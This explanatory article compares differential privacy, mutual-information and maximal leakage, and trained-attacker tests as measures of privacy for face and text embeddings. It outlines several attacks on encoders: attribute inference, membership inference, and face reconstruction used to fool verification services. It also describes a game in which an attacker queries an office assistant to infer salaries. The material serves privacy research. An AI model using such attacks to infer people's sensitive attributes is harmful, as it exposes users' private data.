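# Differential privacy, information-theoretic leakage and attacker tests as measures of privacy for learned representations

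## What is a learned representation supposed to hide, and from whom?

A learned representation, or embedding, is a vector that a neural network computes from raw data such as a photograph, a voice recording or a medical record. Two widely used face recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, turn a picture of a face into 128 and 512 numbers respectively, and other programs then work from those numbers instead of the picture. One proposed way to protect people's privacy is to compute the vector on their own device and release only that, so that a company can do a particular job without seeing the raw data. Whether this keeps information not needed for that job private depends on what "private" means, and researchers have defined it in three ways. The first is differential privacy (DP), the second measures leakage using information theory, and the third tests how well a trained attacker can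 infer private information from the vector.

### The setting

A phone app might detect whether its user is smiling without the photograph leaving the phone. An encoder network on the phone turns the photograph into a vector and sends the vector to the company's server, where a second network classifies the user as smiling or not smiling. Engineers call this arrangement model partitioning, and Song and Shmatikov (2019) note in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that people use it both to spread the computing work and to protect the inputs. But someone who holds the vector might want to know the user's ethnicity.

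X is the input (the photograph), Y is the task label (smiling or not), and S is the sensitive attribute (ethnicity). The representation Z is the vector that the encoder f computes from X and releases in its place. So Z = f(X), possibly with random noise mixed in. To keep the arithmetic simple, let S be 1 for members of one ethnic group and 0 for everyone else.

The most likely attacker is the company that receives the representation. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) points out that a provider given a face embedding for one task can learn other things about the user from it. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a provider "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but then tries to extract more information from what it received. An employee with access to the stored vectors could do the same.

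The attack needs little skill. In Song and Shmatikov's version, the attacker collects photographs of other people labelled with their ethnicity, runs each one through the encoder, trains an ordinary classifier to predict S from the resulting vectors, and applies it to the vector of the person they care about. The attacker has to be able to query the encoder but doesn't need to see inside it. That is a modest assumption when every user's phone has a copy of the encoder, and Guo and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security should rest on a secret key and never on keeping the method secret. The attacker also doesn't need many labels. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) concentrates on attackers with 10 to 50 labelled examples per class.

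A smile detector's vector can carry ethnicity, even though the network wasn't trained to predict it, because a network that learns to read faces picks up general features that are useful for other questions too. Song and Shmatikov found race in the vectors of a gender classifier, although the two labels were almost unrelated in their data. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect smiling and found that its vectors helped an attacker guess whether the dataset labelled a face "White". *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) also reports demographic leakage from embeddings of voice, gait, gaze and typing.

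No encoder can prevent all of the leakage. If smiling is more common in one group than in the other, a correct answer about smiling already shifts the odds on S. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. A user who wants the service has to accept that much, so Z should be judged on what it reveals beyond it.

### Membership, attributes and reconstruction

Guessing ethnicity from Z is called attribute inference. Papers on the privacy of embeddings often discuss it alongside two other attacks, and a defence against one of the three may do nothing to stop the others.

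Membership inference concerns the encoder's training data. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, define it as a game. A referee trains a model on a sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that sample or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker has to say which it is. In their example of the harm, a model is trained on patients with an infectious disease, so learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Released vectors can make this attack much easier. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) describes a simple nearest-neighbour test on embeddings of heart recordings that identified participants perfectly in the smallest groups of patients for two of the encoders.

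Researchers disagree about how much harm membership inference causes. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership reveals a person's attribute with certainty only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case an attacker already knows who is in it. This objection doesn't apply to the hospital example, where everyone in the training set has the same diagnosis, but people in most training sets don't share a sensitive attribute in this way.

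Attribute inference here concerns a person whose data the encoder processes only after training. (Salem and colleagues use the term for filling in a missing field of a training record.) The smile app's user was probably never in the training set, so hiding who was in it does not protect them.

Reconstruction means rebuilding X from Z, or coming close enough to matter. Song and Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the words of a text from popular sentence embeddings. The attacker in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from one leaked vector, trains a reconstruction network on public or synthetic faces, and shows the rebuilt face to a recognition system to gain access. This does not require an exact copy. Guo and colleagues aim only for another picture of the same person, and commercial face verification services accepted most of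 the faces they generated.

A reconstruction of a face that is good enough to show the person's ethnicity also reveals that attribute, S. But an encoder that outputs only S reveals the attribute completely without letting anyone reconstruct the face. Membership leakage is separate from both. An encoder with random weights has no training data whose membership could leak, but if it is invertible, anyone who has Z can recover the photograph.

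### Measuring what an attacker gains

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of S is the average number of bits it takes to settle its value:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of people with value s. If the two groups are the same size, H(S) is 1 bit. If only one person in ten has S = 1 it is 0.47 bits, because "0" is already a good guess. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone has seen Z. Mutual information is the difference:

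I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Information-theoretic leakage is zero exactly when the representation vector Z and the secret S are independent, and in that case no attacker can guess S better with Z than without it.

Bits are hard to picture, though, and a more direct approach is to look at an attacker's guesses. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, define the inference advantage of an attacker g as the gap between how often g says "1" when that is true and how often g says it when it is false:

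Adv(g) = | Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0) |

Suppose an attacker answers "1" for 70% of the people with S = 1 and for 40% of the people with S = 0. The advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. An attacker who ignores Z has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1. An attacker who is always wrong also has advantage 1, because the definition takes the absolute value to account for the fact that anyone could reverse the answers.

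Balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's success rates in the two groups, expresses the same result on another scale. The attacker above is right about 70% of the people with S = 1 and 60% of those with S = 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.65. For any attacker who does no worse than chance, balanced accuracy equals (1 + Adv)/2, so 0.5 means the attacker has no advantage. Salem and colleagues give the reverse conversion, in which advantage is one less than twice the success rate when both values of the secret are equally likely.

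Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one group is small. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tested which of 113 attributes a classifier could read from face embeddings. Their test set for "baby" had 15 positive and 3,913 negative examples, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. They reported balanced accuracy instead. On FaceNet embeddings, their classifier scored 55.1% for "baby", barely above chance, and 97.4% for "White".

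All these figures describe one attacker. What could the best possible attacker do, one who knows the true joint distribution of S and Z? Any attacker who sees only Z amounts to a list of the vectors that get the answer "1" (guessing at random on some of them cannot raise the advantage). The advantage is then the difference between the probability of landing on that list for people with S = 1 and the same probability for people with S = 0. Choosing the list that makes the difference as large as possible gives, by definition, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations:

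max Adv(g) = TV(P₁, P₀) = ½ ∫ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)| dz

Here P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of Z in the two groups, and p₁ and p₀ are their densities. Zhao and colleagues prove the equality. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, show that the best strategy is to guess "1" wherever p₁(z) is at least as large as p₀(z). *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives the same result in terms of error, with the lowest achievable balanced error rate equal to half of one minus the distance.

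A small example shows how an attacker can fall short of the best attacker. Suppose Z takes only three values, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for people with S = 1, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for people with S = 0. An attacker who guesses "1" on a and b is the 70/40 attacker from before, with advantage 0.30. The best attacker guesses "1" only on a, because b and c are both more common among people with S = 0. Its advantage is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, which is the total variation distance. A test that tried only the first attacker would understate the leak by a quarter. Tests of real encoders usually have this limitation, because nobody can write down p₁ and p₀ for an ordinary neural network, and any attacker someone trains gives only a lower bound on the best attacker's advantage.

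The measures also respond differently to the relative sizes of the groups. In the toy case, mutual information is about 0.15 bits when the groups are equal and 0.06 bits when only one person in ten has S = 1, while the total variation distance stays at 0.40. Plain accuracy is the worst measure here. When one person in ten has S = 1, S = 0 is the likelier value for every vector, so an attacker who wants to be right as often as possible guesses 0 for everyone and gains nothing from Z. Yet Z still leaks information about people in the smaller group, because seeing the vector a raises the probability that S = 1 from 10% to 36%.

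### What each family of definitions fixes

Differential privacy limits how much changing one person's record can alter the probability of any output. Its local form applies this limit to changes in the input on one person's phone. Information-theoretic measures of leakage, such as mutual information and maximal leakage, use the joint distribution of the data X and the representation Z to quantify how much an ideal observer could learn from Z. Maximal leakage covers every function of X at once. An attacker test trains a model to predict the sensitive information S from Z and reports how often the model succeeds.

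| | The secret | The data distribution | The attacker's power | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One person's record; in the local form, the whole input X | No assumption | Unlimited | Worst case |
| Information-theoretic leakage | A named S, or any function of X | Known or estimated | Unlimited | Usually an average over people |
| Attacker test | A named S | Whatever the test data represent | The models that someone trained | An average over the test data |

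The last column matters because an attack can have an average accuracy near 50% and still work reliably on a few people, as Salem and colleagues warn, and outliers run a higher risk than typical users. Similarly, Stadler and colleagues call their own leakage measure significantly weaker than local differential privacy because it averages over the population.

The most obvious misunderstandings concern the first column. For example, a company could train its smile detector under differential privacy, truthfully advertise this, and still be able to infer each new user's ethnicity from the vector it receives.

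## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it leave unprotected?

The company's claim would be true because differential privacy (DP) protects the people whose photographs trained the detector, and a new user isn't one of them. DP began as a rule for publishing statistics about a database. Suppose a hospital wants to announce how many of its patients smoke without revealing whether any particular patient does. It can add random noise to the count before announcing it, and DP limits how much the announced number may depend on any single patient's record.

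### The definition

Let M be a randomized computation that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a noisy count or a trained neural network. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ T) + δ

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, so the definition needs no assumption about how people's data are distributed. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, sets δ to zero, which researchers call pure DP. Under pure DP, one person's record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. Since ε limits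 a ratio of probabilities, it isn't a count of leaked bits.

For the count of smokers, Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, and set its scale to 1/ε. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, and shifting the curve by that much changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, regardless of how many people the hospital treats.

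The extra term δ relaxes the guarantee slightly, and it has to be very small. A program that publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. In a database of n people, δ = 1/n would expose one person on average. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) finds that the guarantee stays meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n. The same example explains why DP limits the ratio of the two probabilities. A limit on only their difference would permit such a program, because each person's chance of exposure is small.

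Papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. In some, adding or removing one record turns one dataset into the other, and in others, replacing one record does. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, which can double ε, so published values of ε are not always comparable.

### Local differential privacy

All of this assumes that everyone trusts the hospital with the raw records. The user of the smile app has no such trust in the company. Local DP deals with this by adding the randomness on the user's own phone, so that the "dataset" is a single input. For any two inputs x and x′, the released vector Z must satisfy

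Pr(Z ∈ T | X = x) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Z ∈ T | X = x′) + δ

This requirement is severe because x and x′ may be photographs of two people of different ethnicities, one smiling and one not, and the released vector must be nearly as likely to result from one photograph as from the other.

The oldest example is a survey method called randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer honestly. On tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is then true 3/4 of the time, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes (3/4) as from someone whose true answer is no (1/4). That ratio gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

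The survey can still estimate the share of the population that would truthfully say yes. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a survey with 30% "yes" answers gives an estimated true share of 10%. But the noise makes the estimate much less precise. With 10,000 people, the estimated number of true yeses has a standard deviation of about 87, whereas a trusted hospital that used Laplace noise at the same ε could publish the number with a standard deviation of 1.3.

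### Why the attacker's skill doesn't matter

Suppose an attacker believes there is a 10% chance that a person's true answer is yes, and then sees that person answer "yes" in the survey. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A "no" would instead lower the attacker's belief to 3.6%. No further analysis of the "yes" can raise the belief above 25%, because the calculation already uses all the information in the answer.

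The general formula, for a prior belief p and δ = 0, is

belief afterwards ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove that this bound and the matching bound on how far belief can fall are together equivalent to pure DP when an attacker is guessing whether someone's record is in a database. They also calculate the prior at which belief can rise most. For ε = ln 3, that prior is about 37%, and it can rise to 63%. The possible rise is smaller for an attacker who is already almost certain either way.

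For a local release, the bound holds for any secret S, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. The probability that someone with S = 1 produces a given vector is an average over the photographs such a person might have taken, and the same is true for S = 0. Any two photographs' probabilities of producing that vector differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the two averages do too.

A database is harder to analyze because an attacker also learns from everybody else's records. Kazan and colleagues describe three ways to isolate one person's contribution. Researchers can assume that the attacker already knows every record except the target's, or that people's records are independent of one another. They can also compare the attacker's belief with the belief the same attacker would have reached from data without the target's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith make this comparison and prove that, for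 any prior belief, the total variation distance between the two beliefs is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. Above ε = 0.69 the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so in this form it is useful only for small ε.

To illustrate the first approach, Kazan and colleagues imagine employees who answer yes or no to whether their manager supports them. The manager sees noisy totals at ε = 0.1 and already knows how everyone but one person answered. If the manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that this person said no, seeing the totals can only move that estimate to between about 48% and 52%.

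An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the output, however much computing power they have or whatever attack they invent later. An attack on Z is a program that takes Z as input and has no other access to X. If every set of vectors has nearly the same probability under x and x′, then so does every set of answers the program might give. Knowledge from other sources can change the attacker's prior belief, but Z can still multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

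The other property is composition, which means that the ε values of separate releases add up. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that each publish statistics at ε. For a patient of both, the combined publications are 2ε-differentially private. Composition makes it possible to track the total privacy loss, but it also means that the guarantee keeps weakening for a service that people use every day. If a surveyor asks the same person the same question twice, with fresh coins, two "yes" answers multiply the odds by 9 and raise a 10% belief to 50%. If a phone sends ten vectors at ε = 1 each, the total guarantee is only ε = 10.

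### From ε to an attacker's advantage

Local DP also gives a limit on the inference advantage. Let a be the probability that an attacker guesses "1" when S = 1, and b the probability of the same guess when S = 0. With δ = 0, DP requires a ≤ e^ε·b. It makes the same demand of the "0" guesses, so 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). Subtracting b from both sides of the first inequality and 1 − a from both sides of the second gives

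a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1)·b  and  a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − a)

Adding these, and writing Adv for a − b, gives 2·Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − Adv), which rearranges to

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

If b is larger than a, the same steps work with the groups swapped. Randomized response reaches this limit. At ε = ln 3, the formula gives 2/4 = 0.50, and an attacker who takes every answer as true gets an advantage of 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.50.

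| ε | Largest possible advantage | Largest possible balanced accuracy | Highest belief from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee permits nearly perfect inference. This is only an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a particular encoder may leak much less, but confidence that it does has to come from something other than ε, such as a different proof or the results of attacks.

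The limit also covers every yes-or-no fact about the photograph, including the one the service needs, because local DP does not distinguish the task label from the sensitive attribute. The company's smile classifier guesses a binary fact from Z, so at ε = 1 its balanced accuracy on smiling cannot exceed 73% either.

### Training records and new users

Most differentially private neural networks are trained with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training picks a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction and amount by which that example would change the network's weights), and moves the weights by the average. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes the two changes that DP-SGD makes to this process. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than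 a fixed length C to that length, which limits how much any single example can contribute. It then adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the gradients. Each round resembles the hospital's noisy count, and composition combines the guarantees for the separate rounds into one for the whole training run.

This method is widely used. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the method's users and mentions VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with DP.

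In DP-SGD, the dataset D is the training set and the output M(D) is the trained encoder. Someone who studies the encoder's weights can learn only a limited amount about any one training photograph. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) lists membership inference and attribute inference about individual training records among the attacks that DP mitigates. This kind of attribute inference doesn't include guessing a new user's ethnicity from Z.

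When a new user opens the smile app, the phone computes Z = f(X) from a photograph that was never in D. Changing this photograph doesn't change the training set, so the DP-SGD guarantee doesn't limit how much Z may change, even if the encoder was trained with ε = 0.1. Local DP also fails if the encoder adds no noise when it computes Z, because each photograph then yields one vector with certainty. If two photographs yield different vectors, the ratio in the local definition is infinite, so no finite ε satisfies it.

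*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on text by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small, a language model, on 8,000 Wikipedia passages with DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The experimenters then recorded the model's sixth-layer vectors for 1,500 new passages and tried to match each vector to its passage by distance. Every match was correct at every ε. This test is easy to fail, because a network that adds no noise when it runs gives the same text the same vector every time. But an attacker with a copy of the encoder and a list of likely inputs has the same advantage.

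According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), the problem is that DP-SGD protects data during training, but the input leaks when the model is used. The DP-SGD models in the paper's own comparison had ε values from about 3 million to 115 million, because adding enough noise for a small ε would have ruined their accuracy. At such values even the training records have no meaningful guarantee, so saying that a model was "trained with DP-SGD" can mean little unless ε is also reported.

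ε can also apply to something smaller than a person. Standard DP-SGD limits the influence of one training example. If a user contributed 50 photographs to the training set, the guarantee for that user weakens to 50ε, because changing all of them takes 50 steps between neighbouring datasets.

Protecting new users requires a separate guarantee that applies when the encoder runs. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proposes a definition for this purpose, on the grounds that research has concentrated on training data. An encoder can also satisfy local DP if it adds enough noise to each vector before release. The training data still needs its own guarantee, because a company could add strong noise to its users' vectors and yet distribute an encoder that reveals who was in the training set.

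### Learning about people from other people

Even for people in the dataset, DP allows some inferences they might object to. Dwork and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that Alice smokes but doesn't know whether she has lung disease. A differentially private study then shows that smoking and lung disease are correlated. The attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, and would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's version, the attacker is a health insurer that raises premiums for all smokers, including those who didn't take part.

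DP allows this by design, because people do studies to learn such facts. But the attack on the smile app works the same way. The attacker learns from strangers' photographs how face vectors vary with ethnicity, then applies this general fact to the user. Applying DP to the strangers' photographs would protect the strangers, but the attacker's classifier could still work well on the user, because DP still allows general patterns to be learned. Only a limit on the user's own vector, such as local DP, hinders the attack.

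In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard that would forbid such inferences. Under it, access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful release can meet this standard in general. Its example is someone who knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can't work out Gross's exact height from this alone, but they can if a database publishes women's average heights by nationality, even if Gross isn't in it.

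The proof turns this story into a general attack. Suppose a useful release lets readers learn a string of facts w that they could not have guessed. A helper who knows the database picks a secret y about a person and converts w into a random-looking key r. The helper then gives the attacker the encrypted secret y ⊕ r, which is y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. This string is close to useless on its own, but an attacker who also has the release can work out w, then r, and then y. The attack still works if the release is noisy, as long as the noisy facts stay close to the true ones, because the helper can add error correction.

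Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but the disclosure is possible because the release is useful, and the same applies to representations. Suppose an attacker knows that the user belongs to the ethnic group exactly if the user is smiling in the photograph. A correct answer about smiling then reveals S. DP therefore makes a relative promise. A bad disclosure can still happen, but it would have been almost as likely without the person's record.

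### Correlated records

The relative promise is weaker when one person's data also show up in other people's records. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an infectious disease as its example. If a patient infected several relatives, deleting that patient's record leaves strong clues in the relatives' records, so the "world without my data" used for comparison already exposes the patient.

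One remedy is to treat all the correlated people as one unit. The guarantee for a group of k people weakens to kε, so this works for a family but not for an epidemic, where everyone's records might be linked. Local DP has the same problem. If five siblings share an ethnicity and each releases one vector at ε = 1, the combined vectors have a total ε of 5, and the limit on an attacker's advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.99.

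Whether this counts as a failure of DP depends on what people are entitled to expect. Even here, DP provides assurance that taking part won't hurt them, because one person's withdrawal would barely change what the attacker infers, but it doesn't keep the inferred fact hidden. Someone who worries about ethnicity leaking from a face vector probably wants the ethnicity itself hidden, and that requires a privacy definition that specifies which fact to protect.

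### Making the attribute the secret

Pufferfish, a framework by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, lets a designer do this. The designer lists the secrets, says which pairs of them an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and specifies a set Θ of distributions from which the data might come. For the smile app, the pair would be S = 1 and S = 0, and the condition on the released vector would be

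Pr(Z ∈ T | S = 1, θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Z ∈ T | S = 0, θ)

for every θ in Θ, and the same with the groups swapped. An attacker whose prior belief matches some θ in Θ can then change the odds on S by a factor of at most e^ε. The earlier derivation carries over, so the advantage on S is again at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). But the condition restricts nothing else about the photograph. If smiling is equally common in both groups, Z could reveal it perfectly.

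In the earlier toy example with three possible vectors, the most revealing one, a, is five times as likely when S = 1 as when S = 0, so ε = ln 5, or about 1.61. The formula then bounds the attacker's advantage at 0.67, but the best possible attacker achieves only 0.40. The bound is loose here because ε depends only on the most revealing value of Z.

The Pufferfish guarantee applies only if the true distribution lies in the set Θ. To check the condition, the designer has to know how vectors are distributed in each ethnic group, and nobody can specify that for photographs of faces. Local DP doesn't require this knowledge because it compares every pair of photographs directly. An encoder that satisfies local DP also satisfies the Pufferfish condition at the same ε, for every S and every distribution, but it has to hide the smile as well.

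*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) builds on Pufferfish to define privacy mainly for secrets about a whole dataset or population. A hospital may want to hide what fraction of its patients have a disease, even though the disease's overall prevalence is public. A company may want to hide the demographics of the population it targets, because they could expose its marketing strategy. Ordinary DP doesn't protect such totals, since it aims to let analysts learn them. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies this definition to the share of an advertisement's audience that has a sensitive attribute. The definition would not hide one smile-app user's ethnicity, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate problem of individual attribute privacy.

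Their work does show what assumptions a usable method needs. They assume a dataset's records are independent draws from one distribution, although the attributes within a record may be correlated. One of their methods adds Gaussian noise and works when the attributes follow a joint Gaussian distribution closely enough. Another requires a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which attributes depend directly on others. A more general method compares output distributions for every pair of secrets, which usually takes too much computation.

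Pufferfish's guarantees also don't always hold when a release is repeated. Bai and colleagues construct a release that leaks nothing about the secret when run once but exposes the entire dataset after as few as two runs. A version for face photographs would work roughly like this. The app publishes the user's photograph beside one of a random person from the other ethnic group, always putting the member of the group with S = 1 on the left. Seeing the pair once doesn't help an attacker guess the user's ethnicity, because the pair is equally likely whichever of the two people is the user. The second time, the app draws a new companion, so the attacker can identify the user as the person who appears in both pairs.

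This example is artificial, but it shows that a Pufferfish guarantee for one vector may give no protection to a person who uses the app daily. Bai and colleagues prove that a set of Pufferfish methods must satisfy extra inequalities if their privacy losses add up. For those inequalities to still hold after the output is processed, they must have the same form as DP's. They advise starting with a differentially private method and calculating what it implies for the chosen secret, given how strongly the data are correlated.

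### Attribute inference beyond a public baseline

*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) connects DP to attribute inference in language models that handle access-restricted data. A language model is sensitivity-aware if it respects access rights. For example, a sensitivity-aware office assistant with access to personnel files tells a manager their team's salaries but refuses the same request from a colleague. In the paper's formal game, an attacker who knows an employee's non-sensitive details questions the assistant and tries to guess a sensitive detail.

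Fazlija and colleagues first prove that some attacker success is unavoidable. If job titles predict salaries, an attacker can guess a salary from the job title without querying the assistant. Suppose there are four salary bands and guessing from the title is right 70% of the time. On the advantage scale they use, random guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1, so this attacker already has an advantage of (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

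They then prove an upper limit for a model trained with (ε, δ)-DP:

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0 this is the limit derived above. It makes sense as a limit on the excess, meaning the increase in the attacker's success that comes from having the employee's record in the training data. It can't apply to everything the attacker knows, because at ε = 1 it is 0.46, less than the 0.60 that the attacker gets from the job title. At ε = 0.1 the excess is at most five percentage points, from 70% to 75%, and DP doesn't reduce the baseline.

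The result also has a narrower scope than the game. The proof compares models trained on neighbouring training sets, but in the game the employee's record is in a database that the assistant consults when it answers. A model trained with strong DP can still copy a salary from a file it has just retrieved, just as a DP-trained encoder can put a new user's ethnicity into Z.

The experiments in the same paper use ordinary fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour, so they don't test the limit. This fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's share of correct responses from 55% to 77%. On malicious requests, the model's success rate rose from 15% to 57%.

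## What do information-theoretic measures of leakage promise?

The usual information-theoretic measure of leakage is the mutual information I(S;Z), the average number of bits of uncertainty about the secret S that seeing Z removes. Like a Pufferfish guarantee, and unlike local DP, it concerns only the named secret. If the secret is ethnicity and smiling is equally common in both ethnic groups, revealing exactly whether someone is smiling counts as zero leakage.

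### The privacy funnel

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) describes the attacker for whom mutual information is the right measure. This attacker assigns a probability to each value of S, rather than making a single guess, and receives a penalty of −log₂ q, where q is the probability assigned to the true value. The penalty is 0.15 bits if q is 90% and 3.3 bits if q is 10%. Before seeing Z, the attacker does best by using each value's share of the population, which gives an average penalty of H(S). After seeing Z, the lowest average penalty is H(S|Z), so Z reduces the average penalty by exactly I(S;Z).

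They then define the privacy funnel, which looks for the randomized encoder that solves

minimize I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

The constraint keeps at least R bits of information about the whole input. For the smile app, the relevant quantity would be I(Y;Z) instead. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) describes the same trade-off but caps the leakage and maximizes the useful information within that limit.

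The funnel is hard to solve because the constraint makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy method that starts by releasing X itself. At each step, it merges the two output values that lower I(S;Z) most without breaking the constraint, and it stops when no merge satisfies the constraint. The method needs a table of how often each value of S occurs with each value of X, which is available for the census data they tested it on but not for photographs.

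The funnel can sometimes release information about X without leaking any about S, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. Suppose photographs come in three equally common types, and the share of people with S = 1 is 20% for type A, 50% for type B and 80% for type C. An encoder that reports only whether a photograph is of type B releases 0.92 bits about X. It reveals nothing about S, because the share is 50% both for type B and for the other two types combined. But the released information may be useless for detecting smiles.

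### What a small number of bits allows

It is tempting to read 0.01 bits as "one percent of the secret", but an attacker can do considerably better than that suggests. Suppose S has two equally common values. Then I(S;Z) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between each group's distribution of Z and the even mixture of the two. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence in bits is at least 2/ln 2 times the square of the total variation distance. Each group is half as far from the mixture as from the other group, so for the best possible attacker

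I(S;Z) ≥ (2/ln 2) · (Adv/2)²  and therefore  Adv ≤ √(2 ln 2 · I(S;Z))

At 0.01 bits the limit on the advantage is 0.12, or a balanced accuracy of 56%. An attacker can come close to this limit. For example, if people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 55.9%, the answer carries 0.01 bits and gives an advantage of 0.118. Because the limit grows with the square root of the leak, guaranteeing an advantage below 0.01 requires a leak of less than 0.00007 bits. The limit is also weaker for smaller groups. If one person in ten has S = 1, the limit at 0.01 bits rises to 0.20.

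Makhdoumi and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind, for any attacker whose loss from a wrong answer is bounded. It also grows with the square root of the mutual information, so making I(S;Z) very small protects against every such attacker. But the bound is loose. When loss is measured by error rate, it allows 0.01 bits to raise an attacker's accuracy by 24 percentage points, while the true limit for two equal groups is 6.

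### Smith's example

Mutual information can also rank two releases in the wrong order. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) illustrates this with an example by Geoffrey Smith. Let X be a random 64-bit key. One program publishes the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes only the number 1. A second program always publishes the first 9 bits of the key.

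Measured by mutual information, the program that sometimes publishes the whole key looks slightly safer than the one that publishes 9 bits (8.17 bits against 9), even though it reveals one key in eight completely. With the other program, an attacker still has to guess 55 bits and succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion tries.

The two programs remove similar amounts of uncertainty on average over all keys, but an attacker who gets one attempt at a key cares about the chance of guessing it correctly.

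### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues therefore build a measure from that chance. Let U be any discrete secret that depends on the input X, possibly with some randomness of its own. An attacker who hasn't seen Z guesses the likeliest value of U. An attacker who has seen Z guesses the likeliest value given Z. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over all possible secrets U, by which seeing Z raises the chance of being right:

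L(X→Z) = log₂ max over U of [ Pr(correct guess of U with Z) / Pr(correct guess of U without Z) ]

A search over every conceivable secret sounds impossible, but the answer has a simple form:

L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z|x)

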